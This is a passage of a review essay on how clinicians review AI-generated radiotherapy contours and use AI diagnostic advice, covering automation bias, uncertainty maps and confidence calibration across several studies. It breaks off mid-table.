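Better software can make patients safer even if reviewers become less vigilant. If errors drop from 10 per 100 contours to 2, and the share that reviewers catch drops from 80% to 50%, missed errors fall from 2 per 100 to 1. The danger is that the department continues to rely on reviewers to catch 80% of errors.

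Manual contouring partly protects against this kind of inattention because the clinician has to look at the scan to place the line. It does not prevent errors caused by tiredness, so a clinician at the end of a long list can still draw the wrong contour.

### Does review remove useful hesitation?

When clinicians contour a scan by hand, they slow down at difficult edges. They zoom in, change the display settings, and redraw the line, and this effort makes them aware that the edge is uncertain. A clinician reviewing an AI-generated contour sees a line that is as crisp there as anywhere else. If clinicians rely on their own difficulty to know when to be doubtful, review could remove that cue and leave them equally sure about easy and difficult regions.

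One hypothesis is that fluency, meaning how easily a person takes in information, affects how carefully people check AI outputs. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that people unconsciously use this ease as a cue and think less about information that is easy to take in. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially among novices.

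Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hard-to-read font made people reason more carefully, but the benefit disappeared when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it in a 2015 paper. Making a task look harder evidently doesn't reliably make people think more carefully. Someone drawing a contour also hesitates because the scan is ambiguous, whereas an ugly font only makes the text harder to read.

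The experiments Koch summarised come somewhat closer to the question. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) recruited 274 people online to solve 20 law school reasoning problems with ChatGPT, and analysed the answers of 246. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem, then answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who had solved the same problems unaided in an earlier study averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the answers were slightly worse when a person checked its work.

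Participants' confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, and the AUC was only 0.62. We would expect this if the chatbot had removed people's sense of difficulty. However, the first experiment had no unaided group of its own, so it can't show whether the same people would have done better without help.

Koch describes the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI. In the first experiment, the researchers' statistical model does support this, with an estimated bias of 0.45 for people using ChatGPT and 0.23 for the earlier unaided sample. The second experiment included an unaided group and promised extra money for accurate self-estimates. Its raw scores tell a different story:

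| Second experiment | Average score out of 20 | Average self-estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Unaided | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. The raw gap between estimated and actual scores is an imperfect measure, because estimates can't exceed 20, which leaves high scorers less room to overestimate. Still, the safest reading is that ChatGPT improved people's answers but not their ability to judge how well they had done.

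These participants were members of the public, not specifically clinicians, and they answered multiple-choice questions. Many also did very little reviewing. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, which carries the university's press release, reports that most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and suggests that this shallow engagement may have deprived them of the cues they needed to judge their own performance. That fits the hesitation hypothesis, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

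A newer experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), suggests the opposite. It compared 704 people across five conditions, one of them without AI. On average, people in every group underestimated their scores on the final test. The AUC averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with ordinary AI help, and the five groups did not differ significantly. But the researchers could calculate an AUC for only about 80 people in each of the no-AI and ordinary-AI groups, because the others got everything right or everything wrong. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 0.1.

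So the idea remains plausible and unproven, and none of these studies measured hesitation among clinicians drawing or checking contours.

### What a draft might free up

There is also a good case for reviewing contours rather than drawing them by hand. Much of manual contouring is dull, and a clinician who has just outlined two lungs may be less careful with the tumour between them. If software handles the easy parts, the clinician can spend more time on the difficult ones. The College similarly says that reviewers are more likely to catch the failures that harm patients if they concentrate on places where an error would coincide with a steep dose gradient. A reviewer also has no stake in the contour, while someone who drew it can become attached to it and may overlook their own mistakes.

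Whether this happens depends on how the department uses the time it saves. The guidance calls protected review time essential and warns that auto-contouring may not reduce clinicians' contouring time. Four months later, in a briefing that urged the government to fund the software, the Royal College of Radiologists (2025) emphasised higher productivity and shorter delays. Both positions can hold if the software saves more time than careful review takes. But a manager who bought it to treat more patients will be tempted to cut review time. NICE, which advises the English health service on new technology, still says more evidence is needed on the time saved after review and editing (*Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*).

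### The Royal College's advice

The College's November 2024 guidance is the most detailed attempt to address these concerns in routine practice. Whoever approves a contour is responsible for it, even if software drew it. The College asks departments to include review time in job plans, and to allow more where the software is known to perform poorly, such as around metal implants or in patients with unusual anatomy.

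Reviewers should check structures in a fixed order, starting with those that matter most for the dose (the targets and the organs next to them), and use the right display settings for each. Checklists can reduce automation bias and leave a record that a person looked at the output. Departments can add other safeguards, such as a second person's review or an automatic comparison of the software's contour with the approved one. Of the steps above, a checklist mostly helps with searching and stopping, and it helps less when a reviewer sees an error but then dismisses it.

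To reduce automation bias, the College suggests teaching users how the AI reasons, emphasising their accountability, displaying the software's uncertainty, and training them on where it is reliable. Teaching users how the AI reasons may help less than expected. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was weak (0.21) and doesn't show that knowledge caused the overestimation, but general lessons about neural networks look less promising than practice on actual failures. The College also proposes such practice, with new reviewers studying local collections of faulty auto-contours.

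It also states that reviewers must keep contouring by hand, even if they have to draw some cases purely for practice. Someone who has never had to find the edge of an oesophagus will struggle to form an independent expectation of where it should be.

*Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein et al., 2026) describes its recommendations as the consensus of national experts in AI and radiotherapy quality assurance. Most of the advice is sensible, and a department would be foolish to wait for trials before adopting it. But although the College cites research in favour of checklists, it doesn't estimate how many more errors a clinician would catch by following its routine.

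### Which judgement should come first?

In the usual workflow, the clinician sees the software's contour before forming a view, though a department could reverse this order. The College notes that if the same person contoured the scan by hand first and then reviewed the auto-contour, both the auto-contour's accuracy and how useful it seemed might change. It doesn't recommend this as routine, presumably because drawing everything by hand would cancel the time saved.

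Before seeing the software's oesophagus contour, the reviewer could mark where the organ should begin and end and outline it on the slice closest to the tumour, which would take less time than contouring the whole organ. The reviewer could then check the places where the software's contour differs from these marks. Koch similarly suggests that users make their own prediction before they see an AI's explanation. The cases that clinicians contour by hand for practice could serve the same purpose without extra drawing, if the department revealed the auto-contour afterwards and recorded where the two differed.

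Answering before seeing the software's output should weaken anchoring, because clinicians form their first answer without its influence. It should also restore the hesitation that comes with working unaided, if that hesitation turns out to matter. It won't remove automation bias, since a clinician can reach the right answer and still drop it for wrong advice. It could also make some errors harder to catch. AHRQ warns that people scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspect, so a clinician who makes the same mistake as the program would be reassured by the agreement.

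The main advantage of having clinicians draw a border before they see the software's may be that it leaves a record. If a clinician draws the correct border and then accepts a wrong one, a colleague can see the change and ask about it. When the software goes first, nobody can find out what the clinician would have drawn.

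## Experiments on reviewing and editing auto-contours

Auto-contouring software can help clinicians work faster and agree with one another more without making their contours more accurate. Researchers have learned more about speed and agreement because these are much easier to measure than accuracy. Few experiments record how confident the clinicians felt.

### Ten lung tumours, each drawn twice

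Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer*, had nine clinicians outline the same ten lung tumours with and without software. The clinicians were four consultant oncologists, four final-year trainees and one senior dosimetrist. They drew the GTV on a CT scan and could consult a PET scan, which highlights tissue that takes up a radioactive sugar. At least a week passed between the two attempts at each tumour. The clinicians used the manual tools first for half the cases and the software first for the other half, so that familiarity with a case would not favour either method.

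With this software, the clinician first outlined the tumour on one or more slices, and the software used that outline to predict the contour on each following slice in turn. Most auto-contouring systems draw the whole tumour without a first outline from the clinician. Because everyone had to find part of the tumour's edge before seeing a suggestion, the process was close to the draw-first arrangement that might weaken anchoring. The results therefore apply only loosely to clinicians who open a scan and find a finished contour.

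Active contouring time (time spent dragging the cursor to draw or edit) fell by 23%. Total time fell only from 22 minutes to 19, because clinicians spent most of it scrolling, changing tools or looking at the scan. The benefit varied a lot. One clinician's active time typically fell by 63%, while another's more than doubled on one patient.

The time spent not drawing stayed the same on average. This is mildly reassuring, since a clinician who trusted the software too much might have spent less time looking at the scan. But the researchers tracked mouse activity rather than eye movements, so they couldn't separate studying the scan from clicking through menus, and 42% of the pauses between drawing actions lasted less than a second.

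To measure agreement, the researchers used an algorithm to merge the participants' own contours into a consensus. The average Dice score against this consensus was 0.73 for contours drawn by hand and 0.77 for those made with the software, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the ten patients. Disagreement shrank mainly where it had been worst. In one patient, the clinicians' contours lay within 3 mm of each other over most of the tumour but spread over 18 mm at its lower end. Collapsed lung caused some of the largest disagreements, because it looks much like tumour on CT. The researchers did not ask the clinicians how confident they were.

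*Evaluation of compartmentalized automatic segmentation for definition of the GTV* tested a setup closer to ordinary review. Software outlined the GTV for 100 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and radiation oncologists then adjusted the contours. Adjusting took 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 12.3 minutes for manual contouring. The software's contours matched the adjusted versions somewhat more closely (average Dice 0.84) than they matched expert contours (0.79). We can't tell from these averages whether the software's draft biased the oncologists towards it or they sensibly ignored differences too small to matter.

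### Closer agreement with a worse contour

Suppose five clinicians mark the edge of a tumour by hand, and their marks fall between 4 mm inside and 4 mm outside the true edge. They then repeat the task with a draft contour on the screen, and each places the new mark halfway between their first mark and the draft. In the table, negative numbers represent marks inside the true edge.

| | Five marks (mm) | Average distance from the group's own mean | Average distance from the true edge |
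|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 2.4 mm | 2.4 mm |
| Draft 3 mm too far in | −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Draft 6 mm too far in | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1.2 mm | 3.0 mm |

Both drafts halve the disagreement between clinicians. The first also makes them more accurate on average, even though the draft is wrong, because it corrects some large individual errors, while the second makes them less accurate. A researcher who compared the clinicians only with one another would get the same result for both drafts.

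The lung study has this limitation, since its reference came from the participants. There are some reasons to doubt that the software biased them all in the same direction. The consensus contours drawn by hand and with software differed by no more than 3 mm in the two patients that Trimpl and colleagues illustrated. The software also based its suggestions on each clinician's own first outline, so there was no single draft to bias them all. But if most of the clinicians mistook the same piece of collapsed lung for tumour, the mistake would appear in both consensus contours.

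### Judging whether an error matters

Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, tested how well clinicians can predict a contour's effect on the radiation dose. They produced 54 variations of target volumes from 14 glioblastoma patients. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists judged whether each variation would make the dose to nearby organs better, worse or no different.

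Unlike the lung study, this experiment had an outcome measure that did not depend on the participants' opinions. The researchers made standardised treatment plans and used them to determine the effect on the organs.

The participants were too pessimistic. They gave the label "worse" to 46% of the variations that made no difference. Four variations improved the dose to the organs, but nobody labelled any variation "better".

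They also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa values ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, where 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If two people would agree on half the cases by chance, those values correspond to agreeing on about 67% and 87% of cases.

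These clinicians worried about harmless changes, whereas an overconfident reviewer would approve harmful ones. If they edited every contour they believed was harmful, they would waste time on nearly half of the harmless variations. This makes it harder to follow the Royal College of Radiologists' advice to edit only where the plan will change. Clinicians who edit organ contours in head and neck cancer often make changes with little effect on dose, according to *Predicting the dosimetric impact of local manual adjustments* (van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues, 2026).

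We can't conclude from this that clinicians are generally too cautious, though, because the question was about the dose to organs, not whether the target still covered the tumour. A smaller target can spare the brainstem by leaving tumour untreated, so an oncologist may understandably hesitate to call it "better". Judging 54 variations in a survey also takes a different kind of attention from spotting one bad contour in a week of good ones.

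The labels also don't show how certain each person was. Someone who is completely unsure whether a change matters may choose "worse" because it is the safer mistake. The 46% could therefore come from firm but wrong beliefs or from doubt, which have opposite implications for calibration. Recording a confidence percentage with each label would have distinguished the two.

In an earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, three radiation oncologists and a program that predicts the dose from the contours assessed 54 contour variants (Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues, 2024, *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*). The program was more accurate, and its assessments took seconds, according to the project's own summary, *Radiation Oncologists vs Deep Learning Dose Prediction*. The same group later built AutoDoseRank, which ranks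 alternative contours by their expected effect on dose. According to *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections*, it ranked them more accurately than three out of four experts.

These are small tests by the software's developers, but the result is not very surprising, because dose depends on the geometry of many overlapping beams, which is hard to work out by eye. A program that estimates dose could help reviewers decide which errors to fix, although they would then have a second machine output to check.

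Clinicians can still disagree when they are shown the dose. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three experienced head and neck oncologists reviewed finished dose plans, rather than contours, and flagged the organs that concerned them. Of the organs flagged, 83% were flagged by only one of the three.

### Showing reviewers where the software is unsure

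One proposal for restoring the hesitation that review may remove is to colour the scan according to how uncertain the software is.

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, tested such a map at Skåne University Hospital in Lund. For each of two structures, the prostate and the rectum, they trained ten versions of a network on overlapping selections from 434 patients. Each version gives every voxel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours including that voxel in the structure. The map shows how much the ten values vary:

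u = √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / 9 )

where pᵢ is the value from version i and p̄ is the average of all ten. If every version gives 0.9, then u is 0 and the voxel appears blue. If five versions give 0.9 and five give 0.1, then u is 0.42, which is near the red end of the scale.

Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience reviewed the software's contours of the prostate (a target) and the rectum (an organ at risk) for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same unedited contours again, this time with the map. In both rounds, they rated the quality of each contour, edited it, and rated their confidence in their final version on a five-point scale. They also timed themselves.

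The results for the prostate varied between the four:

| Oncologist | Editing time per patient with the map (both structures) | Median Dice between final prostate contour and draft, without map → with map | Confidence in final prostate contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Unchanged (own estimate) | 0.98 → 0.98 | No clear change |
| C | 15% shorter | 0.98 → 0.99 | No clear change |
| D | 14% shorter | 0.98 → 0.99 | Lower |
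| E | 33% shorter | 0.97 → 1.00 | Higher |

All four oncologists changed fewer voxels of the prostate contour in the second round. The number of edited voxels fell by half in the areas the map marked as most certain. The main effect seemed to be that the oncologists left these areas alone, whereas the researchers had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. The number of edited voxels for the rectum showed no clear trend.

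The most worrying case is Oncologist E, who worked a third faster with the map, accepted the prostate drafts with almost no changes, rated them more highly and felt more confident. E may have learned to stop making unnecessary edits to good contours, or may have relied on the map too much and approved bad ones.

Oncologist D, by contrast, felt less confident about both structures and did not find the map helpful, yet still edited the prostate less and finished sooner. D's drop in confidence conflicts with Rogowski and colleagues' suggestion that fewer edits mean more trust, since people can evidently defer to a draft without feeling sure about the result.

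Across all four oncologists, confidence in the prostate contours was slightly lower with the map. The AUC was 0.44, which here means the chance that a rating given with the map is higher than one given without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean no change. The researchers considered the shift too small to matter clinically, and they found no clear change for the rectum.

We can't tell whether the map made the edited contours more accurate, because the researchers compared them only with the software's draft and with each other, not with an independent reference. For one patient, oncologist B's final prostate contour had a Dice score of 0.91 against the draft without the map and 0.98 with it. B either made needless edits the first time or skipped necessary ones the second time. The quality ratings aren't independent evidence of accuracy, because the same oncologists gave them.

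### A second look, with or without a map

Repetition is a simpler possible explanation for the faster work in Lund. The oncologists always got the map in the second round, after they had edited every contour once. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*. Six clinicians edited contours of the mesorectum, the fatty tissue around the rectum, for ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions two months apart. In each session, the clinicians had uncertainty maps for five patients and none for the other five, so repetition affected both conditions. Several of the researchers had also worked on the prostate study.

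The researchers made the drafts and maps from contours that five people had already drawn for each patient. They used one person's contours, picked at random, as the draft and made the map from the disagreement among the five. But they told the clinicians that a deep-learning model had produced both. This gave them good drafts, and maps that marked places where experts really do disagree.

The maps made almost no difference. Median editing time was 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 without it, and the amount of editing was similar. Between the first and second sessions, however, median editing time fell by 45%, from 6.2 minutes to 3.4, and the amount of editing fell by more than 60%. These figures come from the conference abstracts of the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO, 2026).

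That drop is larger than any the prostate researchers saw with their map. Repetition alone could easily explain the time their oncologists saved. It explains the reduction in editing less well, because repetition should have reduced edits to the rectum as well as the prostate, and edits to the rectum did not clearly fall. Perhaps the rectum drafts needed less editing to begin with.

The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. The rectal study had only about 60 edits in each condition, and editing times varied widely, so it could have missed a true saving of about a minute, roughly what two of the prostate oncologists gained. Its results still make a large benefit unlikely, at least when the drafts are good.

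In questionnaires and interviews, the clinicians expressed little trust in the maps. Maruccio and colleagues report that the clinicians used the maps mainly to confirm decisions, and that workload, mood, memory and anchoring influenced their editing more than the maps did. If a reviewer consults the map only after making up their mind, a blue area could make them more confident without changing the contour or its accuracy. The interviews suggest this possibility but can't show how often it happens.

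In *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to segmentation uncertainty because, they report, clinicians find maps that vary voxel by voxel hard to act on. A threshold is easier to read, but it makes everything below the cut-off look safe to skip. In *The value of segmentation uncertainty for guiding expert contour correction*, Stoffijn, Savenije and colleagues (2026) also studied prostate radiotherapy, where therapists have to correct contours as part of adapting treatment.

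### When the software is confidently wrong

The prostate map measures how much ten networks disagree, not how likely they are to be wrong. Any two of the networks shared eight-ninths of their training patients. If the contours for those patients consistently stopped a few millimetres short of the bottom of the prostate, all ten networks would probably learn to stop there too. The map would then show the missed tissue in blue, the colour that marks agreement.

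The formula also does not measure a second kind of uncertainty. If all ten versions give a voxel a value of 0.5, halfway between the two answers, u is still 0 because the ten values are identical.

Suppose a set of contours contains 100 important errors, 80 in areas the map marks as uncertain and 20 in areas it marks as certain. Without the map, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in each area, or 60 in total. With the map, the reviewer looks harder at the uncertain areas and catches 75% of the errors there, but only 30% of those in the certain areas. The total caught rises to 66, but the number missed in the certain areas also rises, from 8 to 14.

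Those 14 would be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer would have no reason to doubt them. Whether a map does more good than harm depends on how many of the software's serious errors fall in areas the map marks as certain. A hospital could estimate that number from its own past corrections before turning on the display.

The oncologists in Lund reported a version of this risk as one drawback, saying that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. Edits in low-uncertainty areas fell by half, which suggests that experienced oncologists may hesitate too. Neither map study tested this risk directly, because neither put a known error in an area that the map marked as certain.

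### Tools that point to likely errors

Beyond colouring the scan, some software sends the reviewer straight to the slices most likely to contain a mistake. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, tried this with a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch proton therapy centre. The two clinicians checked head and neck organ contours, first slice by slice as usual and then in an order set by the tool. They had five minutes for each task and marked the slices they would edit, without editing them.

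The tool ranked slices by a weighted score:

priority = w₁ × uncertainty + w₂ × dose + w₃ × error

The clinicians chose the weights. The researchers calculated the last term by comparing the software's contours with those from the patient's original treatment, but they told the clinicians that an automatic method had produced it. If the original contours were right, the clinicians could have relied on this term as a nearly perfect error detector.

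They preferred to rank slices by dose, which they already understood. They found the tool cumbersome and the suggested order tiring and confusing. The technologist partly went back to checking the slices in sequence. This is understandable, since people follow an organ through a scan by scrolling, and jumping from slice 40 to slice 12 makes that harder.

The study had only two participants, so it tested the tool's design, not how many errors the tool helps people catch. The technologist also accidentally saw the same patient in both parts. The researchers then simulated the process for 42 patients and concluded that such tools could save time if clinicians spent no more time on each slice and the clinic accepted some loss of contour quality. The second condition is a major one because the review is meant to protect quality.

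Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues left the jaw out of their analysis because clinicians tend to skip it. They explained that errors there matter little clinically and that clinicians are very confident in the software's contours of bone. Some clinicians apparently decide what to check based on their confidence in the software. Skipping the jaw may be reasonable, but the same habit would be dangerous with a structure where errors matter more.

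### Confidence ratings without right answers

These experiments mostly supply either a right answer or a statement of confidence, but not both for the same decision.

| Experiment | Clinicians and patients | Possible right answer | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tumours | 9 and 10 | Consensus of the participants' own contours | No ratings |
| Glioblastoma targets | 7 and 14 | Standardised dose plans | Better, worse or no change |
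| Prostate maps | 4 and 35 | None used; the draft was the baseline | Confidence in each final contour |
| Rectal maps | 6 and 10 | Contours by other people | Opinions of the maps |
| Error-flagging tool | 2 and 3 | Contours from the original treatment | Opinions of the tool |

The glioblastoma experiment comes closest to measuring competence at one step of review. Its labels show that clinicians made many mistakes and tended to err towards caution, but they can't show whether the clinicians knew which of their answers were unreliable. The lung study provides no evidence about calibration. The rectal and error-flagging studies show only how much people trusted the displays.

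The prostate study has the most useful ratings, and further analysis could probably reveal more. The four oncologists each rated two structures in 35 patients, twice, which makes 140 ratings per person and 560 overall. Rogowski and colleagues published all the answers and have released scans and contours from the hospital's patients on request. If they supplied the edited contours, and several independent experts outlined the same 35 patients, researchers could check whether low confidence went with worse final contours.

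This would measure metacognitive sensitivity but not calibration, because "somewhat confident" isn't a probability. It's also possible that nearly all the contours were fine. Four oncologists editing good drafts may have made too few serious mistakes to show whether they could recognise their own errors.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can make up for the shortage of mistakes by deliberately adding errors to the contours. Of these five experiments, the glioblastoma experiment comes closest to such a test, but its participants judged the consequences of variations rather than deciding whether to approve a contour for treatment.

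Researchers could build on the method of the rectal study, in which clinicians believed they were editing a model's output but a person had drawn it. This method lets researchers control exactly what reviewers see. They could replace the good contour with one that stops 3 cm too early or leaves out a piece of tumour. Half the reviewers would get a map that marks the faulty area as certain, and the other half would get no map. All of them would decide whether to approve the contour and state how likely their decision was to be right.

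If the reviewers with the map missed more errors and felt more confident than those without it, the map would have made them overconfident. Giving other reviewers an accurate draft of the same scan would also provide the comparison that the bladder cancer study lacked.

These tests would use data from past patients, so a missed error would harm nobody. However, reviewers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual. Researchers could avoid this by hiding faulty contours in the normal workload, but then someone would have to guarantee that all of them were removed before treatment.

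## Experiments on confidence in diagnosis with AI advice

A doctor's confidence is easier to check in a diagnosis than in a contour, because a doctor reading a scan for disease usually picks one of a few answers, and a biopsy can often show which one was right. Researchers have also deliberately given doctors wrong advice in diagnosis experiments, which they have not yet done for contouring.

### Confidence without AI

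Doctors can be badly overconfident on hard cases without AI advice. In a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, made 2,806 decisions about whether bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the hard X-rays they were right only about 37% of the time, yet their confidence stayed at about 80%. Gueta (2026), in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, reported the results on the Israeli news site ynet after the journal *Radiology* published the paper. Gueta mentions no AI advice, so the study serves as a baseline for unaided diagnosis.

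The 37% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the hard X-rays must have misled people, for example by showing a harmless feature that looks like a tumour. If the researchers classed X-rays as hard because most people got them wrong, that selection also explains some of the gap between confidence and accuracy, since even a well-calibrated reader looks overconfident on cases chosen because readers got them wrong. Still, these clinicians felt little need for a second opinion on the hard X-rays, even though they needed one.

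Physicians were often overconfident before they had AI advice. Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave physicians written cases and found that accuracy fell steeply on the difficult ones while confidence fell only slightly. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review for radiology teachers, reports a weak correlation between physicians' perceived abilities and outside assessments of them, with overconfidence more common than underconfidence. Finding that doctors who use AI are overconfident therefore doesn't show that the AI caused it.

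### Barrett's oesophagus with and without software

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Early growths are hard to spot, even for specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of the condition. Pathologists had confirmed that 51 of the videos showed cancer or precancerous growth and 45 did not.

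The software coloured the areas it flagged as suspicious. Each endoscopist judged half the videos alone and then again with the software, and did the other half in the opposite order. They rated their confidence from 0 to 9 each time.

The paper's breakdown of decisions covers 1,034 pairs of judgements, one made with the software and one without. Its counts give these accuracy figures:

| | Pairs of judgements | Right without software | Right with software |
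|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 880 | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Software wrong | 154 | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| All | 1,034 | 68.7% | 74.5% |

Wrong output lowered the endoscopists' scores by only about 10 percentage points. The last column alone suggests a drop of 46 points, but the endoscopists were already doing badly on those videos by themselves. People and software evidently struggled with many of the same videos. This is a problem for human review, which works best when the reviewer is good at the cases the software gets wrong.

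Roser and colleagues also give the average confidence for the decisions that endoscopists changed. Confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when endoscopists went from a wrong answer to a right one, and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they went from a right answer to a wrong one. The second rise isn't statistically significant, but it comes from only 31 decisions and is slightly larger than the first. Endoscopists ended up a little less confident after switching to a wrong answer than to a right one, but changing their answer seems to have made them more confident in both cases.

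Confidence and accuracy also diverged when the endoscopists used the software first and then worked without it. Their confidence fell, but their accuracy did not. Perhaps the software had raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Or perhaps they remembered its answers from the first viewing, which would have kept their accuracy up even though they felt less certain without the coloured overlay.

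Flickering in the coloured overlay could have helped them recognise when the software was less reliable. The software kept an area coloured for more than three seconds without a break in 82% of the successful corrections, compared with 37.5% of the harmful ones.

### Rejecting good advice

The endoscopists lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 240 pairs of judgements the endoscopist was wrong alone and the software was right, and in only 86 of these did the endoscopist get the right answer with its help. Researchers describe this kind of result with two ratios:

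RAIR = cases where the doctor switched to the right answer / cases where the doctor was wrong and the advice was right

RSR = cases where the doctor kept the right answer / cases where the doctor was right and the advice was wrong

The endoscopists were fairly good at resisting bad advice, with a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 71% (50/70), but poor at taking good advice, with a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 36% (86/240). A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

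If the participants had always followed the software, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74.5%. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have added about 16% more correct assessments, but that figure includes only the 165 judgements that participants got wrong when the software was right. Blind trust would also have lost the 55 judgements they got right when the software was wrong. The net gain would still be large, at 110 judgements, or about 11 percentage points.

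The paper attributes the rejections to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept advice from a machine. In interviews, endoscopists often could give no reason except that the output "did not feel right". However, 11 of the judgements the paper counts as aversion fit this explanation poorly, because the endoscopist was initially right, the software agreed, and the endoscopist then changed to a wrong answer. People sometimes change their minds for no good reason when they watch a difficult video a second time. The abstract also overstates how often initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. It reports 9%, but the paper's counts give 31 out of 710, or about 4%.

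Doctors using language models have shown a similar reluctance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. Physicians with access scored a median of 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did benefit, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. In that trial, doctors working with the AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

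Written cases probably make the model look more accurate than it would be with real patients, because somebody has already chosen which facts to include. A doctor who has often seen software fail on messy real cases might be right to discount its advice a little. But the Barrett's trial used videos from real examinations, and the doctors in it also missed much of the benefit the AI could have given them.

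### Advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or just because it is advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these two explanations. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI in one condition and to an experienced radiologist in the other. Every participant got accurate advice on six X-rays and inaccurate advice on two, and the researchers randomly varied which two.

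Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. This is a good reason not to treat a survey about trust in AI as a measure of how staff will behave.

When the advice was inaccurate, radiologists were right on about half of the X-rays and the other physicians on about 38%, judging by how many in each group got none, one or both right. With accurate advice, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher among radiologists and 38 points higher among the others. The study had no group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from accurate advice helping and how much from inaccurate advice hurting.

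Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists misread both of the X-rays that came with bad advice, and they call such participants "susceptible". Another 28% got both right. Two X-rays are far too few to show that there are two types of radiologist. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each one right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. A hospital that used a test like this to identify susceptible doctors would mostly pick out doctors who got both wrong by chance.

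Both groups were more confident when their diagnosis was right, so their confidence did carry some information. Gaube and colleagues also report that physicians felt less sure about inaccurate advice even when they relied on it. Some therefore followed advice they doubted, and a rule that sends doubtful cases to a colleague might have caught some of those errors.

Much of the harm from bad advice occurred on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place readers are known to neglect, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. Readers who don't think to look there can't tell that the advice is wrong.

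### 223 physicians and a wrong label

Feedback may not be enough to correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments about a fictional disease. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients and was told that an AI had classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

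The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
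|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
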